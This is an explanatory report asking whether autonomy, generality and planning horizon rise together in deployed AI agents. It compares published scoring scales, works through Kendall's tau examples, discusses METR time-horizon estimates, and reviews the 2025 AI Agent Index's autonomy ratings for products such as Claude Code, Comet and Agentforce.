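# Autonomy, generality and planning horizon in deployed AI agents: do they rise together?

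## What would it mean for autonomy, generality and planning horizon to rise together?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that uses tools to act towards a goal, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers. The tools are software that the system can operate, such as a web browser, a calendar or a code editor, and each use of a tool is a tool call. An agent is deployed if people already use it in their work or daily life. Examples include a coding assistant that edits files and runs tests, and a customer service agent that updates a company's records.

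Researchers and companies disagree about what counts as an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which stresses that a language model directs its own process and use of tools. People use the word "agent" for programs that call a tool, pursue an objective through many steps, or change their behaviour over time. Lassiter and Bent therefore treat "agenticness" as a matter of degree, along five dimensions. Deployed agents differ in many ways, including autonomy, generality and planning horizon.

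**Autonomy** is how far an agent acts without a person's input or approval. An office assistant with little autonomy might draft a meeting reminder and leave the user to send it. One with more autonomy might read the calendar, then write and send the reminder itself, and the user would find out from the sent folder. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) point out in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that more autonomy saves people effort but requires them to direct or check the agent less.

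**Generality** is how wide a range of tasks and domains an agent can handle. A chat assistant that can translate a letter, suggest a reply and explain a tax form is more general than a driverless taxi, even though driving is a difficult job. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel require that the agent operate effectively across the range, so a system that attempts everything but does most of it badly does not count as general.

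**Planning horizon** is the length, in steps or time, of the course of action an agent plans and carries out. Looking up a train takes one step, while arranging a week's travel means comparing routes, booking in a sensible order and changing later bookings if the railway cancels a connection. A program that checks a web page every hour for a year still has a short horizon, because it only repeats a one-step plan. Some schemes instead score goal complexity, which is how far an agent breaks a high-level aim into subgoals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest roughly estimating goal complexity by comparing the number of steps in a plan with the number people need for comparable tasks.

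### One scale or a profile

If the three dimensions rise together, a single scale from tool to agent may be good enough. A regulator who knew that a product ran unsupervised could infer that it probably also handled many kinds of tasks and planned far ahead, and could write rules for "level 4 agents" without much more information. If they don't rise together, each agent needs a separate score for each dimension.

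Kasirzadeh and Gabriel favour profiles because each dimension creates a different problem for whoever oversees the system. High autonomy calls for continuous monitoring and a way to override the agent. Rules written for one sector may not cover a highly general system. Complex goals make it hard to check whether the agent did what its user wanted. On this view, a driverless taxi needs close supervision on the road but hardly any rules outside transport, while a chat assistant that waits for every prompt needs much less supervision but rules that cover many sectors. The two might still have similar average scores.

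*Active Inference* (2026) objects more generally that linear levels imply autonomy is a single spectrum when it has several dimensions. That is right conceptually, but different dimensions can still rise together in practice, as height and shoe size tend to. Whether autonomy, generality and planning horizon do so depends on which agents companies have built and how people use them.

### Three claims that sound alike

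"Rising together" can mean at least three things.

Rising together can mean that the three dimensions correlate across agents, so that at a given moment, products with more autonomy also tend to have more generality and a longer planning horizon. This claim is only about how products rank relative to one another. It would hold perfectly even if every product scored low on all three dimensions, as long as those that scored slightly higher on one also scored slightly higher on the other two.

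Rising together can mean that many agents are high on all three dimensions at once. Concern about agents is often about this combination. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan et al., 2023) lists four characteristics that it associates with agency, "especially in combination": reaching a goal without detailed instructions, affecting the world without a human intermediary, acting as if in pursuit of a quantifiable objective, and planning over the long term. High scores on all three dimensions can be common even when the scores are uncorrelated. If every product scored 4 or 5 out of 5 on each dimension, with the 4s and 5s falling at random, all of them would be high on all three, but knowing one score wouldn't help in guessing another.

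Or it can mean that all three increase over time, so that this year's agents exceed last year's on each. That could be true even if, in any one year, makers traded one dimension against another, selling general agents with little autonomy alongside narrow agents with a lot of it.

### What counts as one agent

To rank agents, we have to decide what counts as a single agent. The *model* is the trained network underneath an agent, and one model may serve hundreds of products. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that tools, memory or a new deployment can change an agent's profile while the base model stays the same. They do not say when one agent becomes a different agent.

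The *product* is what a company offers to users. It is the natural unit for comparing the market, but an awkward one, because a single product can include both an ordinary chat mode and a research mode that works largely alone, as Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) observed in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. A *configuration* is one product under one set of permissions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requires the user to approve each action by default, but the user can switch to automatic approval, which gives the same product a quite different degree of autonomy. A *session* is one stretch of work for one user. The same configuration may be used to fix a typo in one session and to rebuild a program in the next.

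The unit of analysis limits what anyone can measure. The record of a single tool call may show whether a person approved it, which bears on autonomy, but it shows little about the length of the plan the call belonged to. Measuring planning horizon takes at least a whole session, and measuring generality takes many, because one session usually concerns one job. A correlation can also hold for one unit and fail for another. For example, broader products might be more closely supervised, while within each product people give the agent more freedom on longer tasks.

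### What an agent can do and what it may do

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. Their example agent has the same model, tools, computer and request at each of five levels of autonomy. The request is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At the lowest level the user plans the work, and the agent suggests search queries, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code. At the middle level the agent draws up the plan and carries it out, consulting the user on which literature to explore and whether the references are reliable. The agent is equally capable at both levels, but at the middle level it is permitted more autonomy and carries out a longer plan, because the long-term planning no longer stays with the user.

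Feng and colleagues also describe the reverse case, an agent that can call only a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision. It has more autonomy but much less reach than an agent that has many tools and stops to ask for feedback. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) also separates autonomy from reach, and adds that whether an action can be undone depends on the action, regardless of who authorised it. Requiring approval before an agent deletes a database changes who is accountable for the deletion but does not make it reversible.

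In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) rate two systems deployed at ExxonMobil, scoring each once for what it is technically able to do and once for what the company allows. One system finds gaps in drilling sensor data, works out the cause and starts a repair job. They judge it capable of level 4 out of 5 but run it at level 3, with a person monitoring, because an ungoverned repair job can corrupt other data downstream. The company could also run it at level 2, where it would only recommend repairs for people to carry out, without changing its capability rating. The other system advises oil-field engineers. The case shows that capability and permission can differ in practice, but it can't show how often they do, since it covers only two systems at one company, rated by the people who designed the rating scheme.

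In Zheng and colleagues' scheme, an agent's capability limits how much autonomy an organisation may grant it. Feng and colleagues, however, allow that a not very capable agent can act alone on simple, well-defined tasks. A limit like Zheng and colleagues' tends by itself to make capability and autonomy ratings rise together, because weak agents cannot score high on autonomy while strong agents may score anywhere.

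Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares a model's estimated ability with working time in a much larger body of use. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, even the 99.9th percentile of uninterrupted working time was about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. METR's figure is the time a person would need, and a model might finish the same work far sooner. Anthropic still concludes that people give models less latitude than the models can handle. The comparison is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't show how large the gap is.

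### Measuring agreement between rankings

A rank correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two orderings of the same items agree. It suits levels of autonomy or generality because it uses only their order. Level 4 is above level 3, but nobody knows whether the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 2 to 3.

Kendall's tau, a common measure of rank correlation, compares items two at a time. The five agents below are invented, and rank 1 is the lowest.

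| Invented agent | Autonomy | Generality | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant that answers when asked | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Desktop assistant that asks before each step | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Coding agent that checks in now and then | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Invoice matcher that runs overnight | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Driverless taxi | 5 | 2 | 4 |

Take autonomy and generality. Five agents make ten pairs. A pair agrees if the same agent is higher on both dimensions, and disagrees if one agent is higher on autonomy and the other on generality. The desktop assistant beats the chat assistant on both, so that pair agrees. The taxi beats the invoice matcher on both, so that one agrees too. The other eight pairs disagree: the taxi has more autonomy than the chat assistant, for instance, and less generality. Tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total:

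τ = (2 − 8) / 10 = −0.6

A tau of 1 would mean that the two orderings were identical, −1 that one was the reverse of the other, and 0 that agreements and disagreements balanced. Here the more autonomous agents tend to be narrower, but with only five agents the evidence is weak. Shuffling the generality ranks at random would give a tau of −0.6 or lower about 12% of the time (14 of the 120 possible orders).

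Three dimensions give three taus, one for each pair of dimensions, and their signs can differ. In the table, horizon orders six of the ten pairs of agents the same way as autonomy, and six the same way as generality, so both taus are slightly positive, at 0.2. The tau between autonomy and generality is strongly negative. For all three dimensions to rise together across agents, all three taus must be positive, so reporting only one or two of them does not test the whole claim.

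By the same arithmetic, a trend over time can look like a correlation across agents. Suppose three agents from one year have autonomy ranks 1, 2, 3 and generality ranks 3, 2, 1, and three agents from a later year have ranks 4, 5, 6 and 6, 5, 4. Within each year tau is −1. If all six are put in one list, the two rankings agree on the order of all nine pairs that span the two years and disagree on all six pairs within a year, so tau is (9 − 6) / 15 = 0.2. Anyone who saw only the combined list would conclude that autonomy and generality went together, although within each year the more autonomous agents were less general.

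### Two kinds of evidence

A catalogue is a dataset with one entry per agent product, which researchers fill in from public documents. Stephen Casper and colleagues published an early one, *The AI Agent Index* (2025), and Staufer and colleagues followed it with a smaller, more detailed catalogue of 30 products. Their annotators read documentation, websites and published papers, and tried demos where they could, but ran no experiments on how the agents behaved. Testing the correlation claim requires comparing many products, which catalogues make possible. Catalogues record what makers built and chose to disclose. Most products span several levels of autonomy, so an entry has to give a range or pick a point within it.

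Usage records show what agents did in real sessions or tool calls. Anthropic drew on two such sources. The first was a sample of nearly a million tool calls made through its public interface, on which thousands of other companies build their own agents. These calls come from a wide variety of agents, but Anthropic could not reliably link them into sessions, so they reveal little about planning horizon. The second was Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow sessions from start to finish, but only in a single product that people use overwhelmingly for software. A later Anthropic analysis covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. These records extend over months, so they can capture change within a product, whereas the catalogue by Staufer and colleagues describes the market on 31 December 2025.

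## How is each dimension scored, and do the scales overlap?

To compute a rank correlation, someone has to score each agent on each dimension. Each scale is a set of written descriptions, and a person decides which one fits the agent. If the description of high autonomy also mentions long plans, the scores for autonomy and planning horizon will tend to rise together, even if the two are unrelated in the agents themselves.

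Later schemes draw on four characteristics of agency from Chan and colleagues (2023): underspecification (managing without detailed instructions), directness of impact, goal-directedness and long-term planning. Chan and colleagues treated agency as a matter of degree but did not divide the characteristics into numbered levels. Their list does not name autonomy or generality.

Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, reviewed 21 peer-reviewed papers and found that Chan and colleagues, like several others, took their idea of autonomy from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. For Russell and Norvig, an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge. A thermostat has no autonomy in this sense, even though it needs nobody's approval, because its designer fixed every response in advance. More recent scales instead measure independence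 from the user.

### Autonomy as the user's role

Feng and colleagues define five levels, L1 to L5, by what the user does while the agent works.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can control |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Helps on demand, and acts only when the user invokes it or approves a suggestion | The whole workflow, including long-term planning |
| L2 | Collaborator | Plans with the user and works on its own share of the tasks | The plan, who does which task, and the agent's work, which the user can take over at any time |
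| L3 | Consultant | Leads the planning and the work, and asks for advice and preferences | Comments, requests for changes, and a pause; often no way to take over |
| L4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets a blocker or needs a signature for a consequential action | Approvals, passwords, and a choice beforehand of which actions need approval |
| L5 | Observer | Plans, acts and works around obstacles alone | Activity logs and an emergency off-switch |

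The example request about generative AI also covers L2, L4 and L5. At L2, the user edits the agent's draft plan and leaves the reading and summarising to the agent, but handles the hypotheses and data analysis. When the agent hits a paywall, it reports this and the user decides to skip the article. An L4 agent chooses the literature itself, whereas an L3 agent would ask the user. It stops for a login or to confirm the format of the final report. At L5, the user sends the request and receives a finished report with code and figures.

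The levels rank the kind of user involvement, not the amount. An L4 agent that encounters a dozen login screens may interrupt its user more often than an L3 agent that asks for advice twice, so a count of approvals in a usage record doesn't translate directly into a level.

Feng and colleagues propose assigning levels by experiment, using an "assisted evaluation". The tester sets a pass mark and first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If the agent passes, it is L5. If it fails, a standby user gives approvals and rejections, as at L4, then advice, as at L3, and so on until it passes. They sketch this procedure but report no results.

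The test measures how much help an agent needs, so a stronger model will get a higher level, and the same agent will get a lower level on harder tasks. This conflicts with how Feng and colleagues otherwise treat autonomy, as a design decision separate from capability. A capable agent whose developer has told it to consult the user at every step is L3 or lower by their definition, but it could reach L5 in the test if the tester let it run alone. Anyone using autonomy scores needs to know which method produced them.

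### Scales from zero to five

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They adapted the autonomy scale from the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels of driving automation. In that scale, the "principal" is the person or group that directs the agent.

| Level | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Depends entirely on the principal | Has no goal | Can't perform a task in any domain |
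| 1 | Does one automated task; the principal directly oversees the rest | Pursues one goal fairly directly | Masters one task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks; the principal stays ready to take over | Pursues one goal through a more complex sequence of actions | Masters a family of closely related tasks |
| 3 | Does most tasks alone; the principal gives input on critical decisions | Breaks a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Works across domains that need different cognitive abilities |
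| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances | Balances and sequences many subgoals, some of them hard | Works across most human cognitive domains |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight | Generates its own goals without limit and interprets vague ones | Performs every human cognitive task |

Efficacy is an agent's power to change its surroundings. Its score combines two judgements. One is the size of the agent's impact, which can be constrained, intermediate or comprehensive. The other is the environment, which can be simulated (a game), mediated (the agent affects the world only through people) or physical. If we number each set of options from 1 to 3, the published grid of scores reduces to a sum:

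E = impact + environment − 1

Observation-only agents score 0. A constrained agent in the physical world gets 1 + 3 − 1 = 3, the same as an agent with intermediate impact in a mediated environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer these scores as rough guides to use before a closer assessment.

Efficacy, which is separate from the three dimensions compared here, overlaps with autonomy. An agent that can act only through a person is limited to a mediated environment, and that person's involvement also tends to lower its autonomy score. The three environments (simulated, mediated and physical) also fit software agents badly. An agent that deletes a live customer database on its own isn't in a simulation, doesn't work through a person and touches no physical object, so raters could reasonably disagree about its efficacy score.

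### Four example profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel apply the scales to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program; ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot without tools; Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model with tools; and Waymo's driverless car.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
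| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Autonomy and generality diverge most clearly. Waymo has the highest autonomy of the four but ranks below both language models on generality, because it only drives. AlphaGo has more autonomy than ChatGPT-3.5 but much less generality. Claude with tools scores one level higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, but both score 3 on generality.

Kendall's tau measures how closely two dimensions agree in ranking the systems. Of the six pairs of systems, autonomy and generality rank one in the same order and three in opposite orders, and two pairs tie on one of the dimensions, so tau is (1 − 3) / 6, or about −0.33. Tau is +0.33 for autonomy and goal complexity, and also for goal complexity and generality.

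These numbers describe only the four systems in the table, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel chose to illustrate their method, not as a sample of deployed agents. ChatGPT-3.5 without tools only answers prompts, so it is not an agent in the sense used here, and excluding it makes the tau between autonomy and generality zero. The profiles do show that a rater using these scales can score a system high on autonomy and low on generality.

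The goal complexity scores are harder to accept as a stand-in for planning horizon. AlphaGo gets 2 because it pursues the single goal of winning, although a game of Go can run to more than 200 moves. ChatGPT-3.5 gets 3 for responding sensibly to "a range of complicated requests", although it answers one message at a time. A ranking by the length of the course of action would probably put AlphaGo first. Handling a range of requests is also closer to generality than to goal complexity. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that ChatGPT-3.5 lacks the reasoning needed to split sufficiently complex requests into subtasks, an ability close to what level 3 requires.

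### How long is a plan?

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have no separate scale for planning horizon. They observe that some definitions of an agent stress long-term planning, while others accept objectives of any length. They argue that the underlying property is goal complexity, which includes the number of steps, the choices at each step, parallel actions, subgoals, competing objectives and constraints.

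The goal complexity scale mixes length with difficulty. One of its examples of a complex goal is choosing the right interest rate for a national economy. That decision is very hard, but the resulting action is to announce one number. Renaming ten thousand files by hand is easy but takes many steps. An agent could therefore move up the scale by handling harder problems without carrying out a longer course of action.

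Researchers who want to measure length itself have several options, and they don't always rank agents the same way.

**Planned steps.** Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's proxy compares the length of an agent's plans with the length of people's, but nobody has defined the size of a step. "Book the hotel" can be one step in a plan or thirty clicks in a browser.

**Tool calls without input.** Tool calls are easier to count, and Staufer and colleagues include an agent in their catalogue only if it can reliably make at least three autonomous tool calls from a high-level request. This low threshold doesn't distinguish an agent that makes four calls from one that makes four hundred. The count also depends on permissions. Under Claude Code's default settings, a repair that takes twenty calls is split into short runs between approvals. With automatic approval, the same repair is one run of twenty, though the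 plan is no longer than before.

**Clock time.** The length of an uninterrupted run depends on how fast the model works, how long its tools take and when the user steps in. Anthropic measured a 99.9th-percentile run length of 42 minutes in Claude Code, and a faster model would lower that figure even if people gave it the same jobs. Waiting for a slow test raises clock time without any extra planning.

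**Human working time.** METR's time horizon uses the time that skilled people need for a task, so the model's own speed doesn't matter. METR first times people on a set of tasks and then runs AI models on the same tasks. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR then fits a logistic curve for each model, which predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time t. In minutes, with a and b estimated for each model, the curve is:

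P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log₂ t))

The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this probability is one half, which is 2^(a/b) minutes. For an invented model with a = 4.2 and b = 0.6, that is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. Its 80% horizon is about 26 minutes, so a horizon means little without its success rate.

### METR's values and their ceiling

In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and estimated time horizons of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling error that had inflated recent models' values by up to 20%. It estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

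These figures become much less certain as they grow. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 hours to 66 hours, and that METR's own staff called the measurement "extremely noisy". To place a model on the curve, METR needs some tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged set as "nearly saturated". In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, to its running chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours". METR warned there that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks, so the chart cannot be used to distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 100.

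METR's capability update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review. The values above predate this update. Models did worse on tasks that called for judgement than on coding. For instance, METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. An agent could therefore have a long planning horizon in software and a short one in another field, which a score based on coding alone would miss.

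Difficulty for AI also doesn't rise evenly with human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated METR's horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with task length. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Between 2 and 30 minutes, a tiny difference in skill can look like a large difference in horizon.

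Some errors in the human times matter less for a rank correlation than for the horizon values. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a blog post with public code, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that counting people's failed attempts would raise models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. But if every human time were wrong by the same factor, every horizon would shift by that factor and the order of the models would not change. An error that grew with task length could still widen or narrow the gaps between models. The wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is a more serious problem for a ranking, because models with overlapping intervals could swap places.

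The larger obstacle is that METR tests models, but this question is about products in use. METR's chart covers public frontier models and sometimes skips a release, so many products would have no score. Products that share a model would share a horizon, even if one company lets its agent work for an hour and another makes it stop after every message. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that records of work inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons than benchmark trends predict, because real work is messier than tasks with a clear pass or fail. Whatever the size of the gap, a test score doesn't measure how long a course of action people let an agent complete.

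### Shared wording

The scales for autonomy and horizon overlap most in the work of Feng and colleagues. They define autonomy by the user's involvement, but start from a robotics definition: the ability to work without a human operator "for a protracted period of time". Duration also appears in their autonomy levels. At L1, the user does the long-term planning. L2 agents can handle more complex, multi-step work than L1 agents, L3 agents take the initiative "over extended time horizons", and L5 agents plan and act over long horizons.

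Staufer and colleagues used some of this wording in the instructions for the 2025 AI Agent Index. Their summary of L3 repeats the phrase about extended time horizons, and they record the level in the same field as planning depth. Their summary of L5 mentions only that the user has no means of involvement. If a rater reads these summaries literally, an agent that completes two-step jobs with no user could be L5 in the Index but not L3. It couldn't be L5 under Feng and colleagues' own description, yet they count their calculator agent, which makes no long plans, as highly autonomous. The rater therefore has to decide whether to follow the example or the wording.

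Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale overlaps with generality instead. Its levels go from one automated task to a range of tasks, then most tasks, then all tasks. If "all tasks" meant every task anyone might set, only a fully general agent could reach the top level. They evidently mean the tasks in an agent's own line of work, since they give Waymo 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality. Another rater could read "all tasks" more broadly and give a narrow agent low scores on both dimensions.

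Goal complexity and autonomy overlap in the Index. Staufer and colleagues test for goal complexity by requiring autonomous tool calls and a task given "without step-by-step instructions". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe autonomy in almost the same terms, as acting without step-by-step guidance. An agent that drew up a forty-step plan but asked for approval at each step could fail the Index's test of goal complexity because of its low autonomy.

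Chan and colleagues' underspecification falls under different dimensions in different schemes. The Index counts the ability to handle vague instructions towards generality, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include it in the top level of goal complexity. Researchers who took generality from the Index and goal complexity from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel could therefore count the same ability twice.

The two autonomy scales also don't match level for level. Staufer and colleagues treat Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's level 3, where an agent does most tasks alone and asks for input on critical decisions, as equivalent to Feng and colleagues' L2, where user and agent share the planning and the work. Level 3 is arguably closer to Feng and colleagues' L3, where the user mainly gives advice. Pooling scores from both scales would require choosing between these mappings, and the choice would move some agents by a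 full level.

Even a modest overlap can produce a sizeable correlation. Imagine 100 agents, scored only as high or low on autonomy and as long or short on horizon, with 25 in each of the four combinations. The correlation is zero. Now suppose that raters follow the wording about time horizons. They mark ten of the unsupervised agents with short plans down to low autonomy, and ten of the supervised agents with long plans up to high autonomy. There are now 35 agents that are high on both, 35 that are low on both and 15 in each mixed group:

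φ = (35 × 35 − 15 × 15) / (50 × 50) = 0.4

The correlation has gone from 0 to 0.4, although the agents haven't changed. Because this kind of overlap pushes scores up together, a positive correlation between autonomy and horizon on these scales is weak evidence that the two rise together in practice. A zero or negative correlation would be more informative, since it would have appeared despite the wording.

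## What does the 2025 AI Agent Index show?

The 2025 AI Agent Index applies Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy to products that people can buy or download. Staufer and colleagues published it in February 2026 and revised the paper in May. It covers 30 products as they stood on 31 December 2025, with 45 fields of information on each.

The 2025 AI Agent Index assigns levels only to autonomy. Generality and goal complexity are entry requirements, which a product either meets or doesn't, and planning depth has no separate scale. The Index can therefore show how autonomy varies across part of the market. The uses that makers advertise and the tools their agents have also give some evidence of generality. The Index can't show by itself whether all three dimensions rise together.

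### How a product gets in

Staufer and colleagues first asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in their web-research modes, for the most significant AI agents available, specifying "actually agentic, not just AI chatbots". This produced 95 candidates. They compared the list with other catalogues, consulted two experts on the Chinese market, then applied three groups of rules.

| Group | Rule | What a product needs |
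|---|---|---|
| Agency (all four) | Autonomy | At least L2, where user and agent share the planning and the work |
| | Goal complexity | At least three autonomous tool calls, made reliably, from a high-level request without step-by-step instructions |
| | Environmental interaction | Write access to a computer and the ability to choose tools |
| | Generality | The ability to handle vague instructions and adapt to new tasks, across a range of related tasks |
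| Impact (any one) | Public interest | At least 10,000 searches, or 20,000 GitHub stars for an open-source project |
| | Market significance | A developer worth at least $1 billion |
| | Developer significance | A developer that belongs to the Frontier Model Forum or the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, or has signed one of two sets of safety commitments |
| Practicality (all three) | Public availability | Open to the public, so no internal tools or limited previews |
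| | Deployability | Works with little set-up and no software engineering skill |
| | General purpose | Can do general-purpose tasks in practice, however its maker advertises it |

GitHub stars are bookmarks that users leave on a code-sharing site. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index rates how much AI developers disclose. Companies made one of the two sets of commitments around the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and the other set is a Chinese equivalent.

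Claude Code shows how the inclusion rules work. With automatic approval, it can plan and act alone, which puts it above L2. It has write access because it edits files and runs commands. It meets all three impact rules, although one is enough: people searched for it 348,625 times in its busiest month, investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion, and Anthropic belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. It is less clear whether Claude Code is general purpose, because Anthropic advertises it as a coding agent. Staufer and colleagues include it because it can do other kinds of work by writing code, but they exclude GitHub Copilot as a narrow coding tool.

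The generality rule and the general-purpose rule exclude different products. A legal agent that drafts contracts, summarises cases and checks filings could pass the generality rule because it is versatile across related tasks, but it would fail the general-purpose rule because all of those tasks are legal. The 95 candidates included Harvey, which makes legal agents, and the coding tools Cursor and Devin, but none of these is among the final 30. The paper lists the rejected candidates without saying which rule each one failed. The L2 minimum and the exclusion of specialists each cut off the low end of a dimension, which affects any correlation among the remaining products.

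The L2 minimum applies to each product at its most autonomous. Claude Code and ChatGPT each also have a mode at L1.

### How the annotators worked

Seven of the paper's authors each filled in a category of fields for all the products, so the standard for autonomy should be fairly consistent across products. A second annotator then reviewed every entry. The two disagreed on 37 of the 1,350 entries (under 3%) and settled those by discussion. The low rate is only weak evidence that they agreed on autonomy, because many of the fields are plain facts, such as a product's website or where its maker is incorporated, which are easier to agree on than whether an agent is L3 or L4.

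Staufer and colleagues also checked the entries using GPT-5.2 with web search, reviewed its suggestions by hand, and gave the companies four weeks to send corrections. Fewer than a quarter replied, and only four sent substantive comments. Most of the autonomy levels are therefore judgements by informed outsiders that the companies have neither confirmed nor disputed.

Many enterprise products are platforms on which customers build their own agents. For these, the annotators described the most capable agent a customer could readily set up, which may be much more capable than the agents a typical customer runs.

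### Autonomy by type of interface

Staufer and colleagues sort the products into three types by how people mainly use them. Enterprise products have two rows here because the user's role changes between building an agent and running it.

| Type | Products | Autonomy reported | How the agents act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | L1 to L3 | Conversation with tools; the command-line agents also edit files and run commands |
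| Browser | 5 | L4 to L5 | Clicking, typing and navigating on web pages |
| Enterprise, while someone designs the agent | 13 | L1 to L2 | AI help with building the workflow |
| Enterprise, once deployed | the same 13 | L3 to L5 | Connections to business software, changes to records |

The chat assistants Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT carry out one set of actions and then wait for the user's next message. With Comet, a web browser from the search company Perplexity, the user sends one request and can't easily steer the agent until it finishes.

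On an enterprise platform, an employee first chooses the triggers, actions and guardrails, usually by arranging blocks on a visual canvas. Eight of the 13 platforms offer AI help with this, which is the basis for the L1–L2 rating at this stage. An event such as a new email or a database change then starts the agent. Staufer and colleagues found that on six platforms, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and n8n, the agent can complete the task with nobody involved. Breeze, from the business-software company HubSpot, is rated L1–L3 in design and L5 in use. HubSpot requires approval for actions by default when a customer creates an agent, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it.

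These ranges fit some products better than others. Staufer and colleagues use L1–L3 to describe "chat-first assistants", but the website of *The AI Agent Index* applies it to chat agents in general, a type that includes ChatGPT Agent at L2–L4 and Claude Code at L1–L4. Perplexity's ordinary search assistant is L2, but Staufer and colleagues' chart of the levels puts its Deep Research mode, which works through a long research question alone, at L5.

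The L4–L5 range for browser agents has more serious exceptions. The same chart puts Atlas, OpenAI's browser, at L2–L4. The AI Agent Index's *Opera Neon* card rates that browser L3 because its agent asks the user for feedback and to confirm the plan. Staufer and colleagues support the L4–L5 range with Comet and with Browser Use, an agent that gives the user no way to step in, but the website lists Browser Use as an enterprise product. Of the five products the website classifies as browsers, at most three can sit entirely within L4–L5, since Atlas and Opera Neon do not. The University of Cambridge's press release about the Index, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, uses the safer wording that "many" browser agents operate at those levels.

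### Autonomy entries for individual products

Each product has a card on the AI Agent Index website with all its fields. The table gives the autonomy entry and advertised use from four of the 30 cards: *Claude Code*, *ChatGPT Agent*, *Comet* and *Agentforce*, Salesforce's agent platform.

| Product | Type and first release | Autonomy entry | Advertised use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Chat, February 2025 | L1–L4. Most like a simple chatbot in plan mode; with automatic approval, plans and takes several steps using different tools | Coding agent |
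| ChatGPT Agent | Chat, July 2025 | L2–L4. User and agent can hand control to each other (L2); the agent can ask for feedback (L3); in some cases it goes ahead without an answer (L4) | Complex tasks "from start to finish" |
| Comet | Browser, July 2025 | L4–L5. The user has no real opportunity to take over or give feedback while the agent works | "Everything that can be delegated", including inboxes, groceries, finances and holidays |
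| Agentforce | Enterprise, September 2024 | L1 in design; L3–L4 for the resulting agent, which can ask for feedback and approval | Eight business uses, among them helping customers and staff, sales work, research, coaching and booking appointments |

All four entries give a range of levels, but the ranges mean different things. Claude Code's range comes from its permission settings. ChatGPT Agent can move between levels within a single job, which worries Staufer and colleagues because a user who is used to asking questions may not foresee that one request will set off real actions on the web. Agentforce's two levels apply to different stages of work and often to different people, with an employee building the agent and a customer talking to it.

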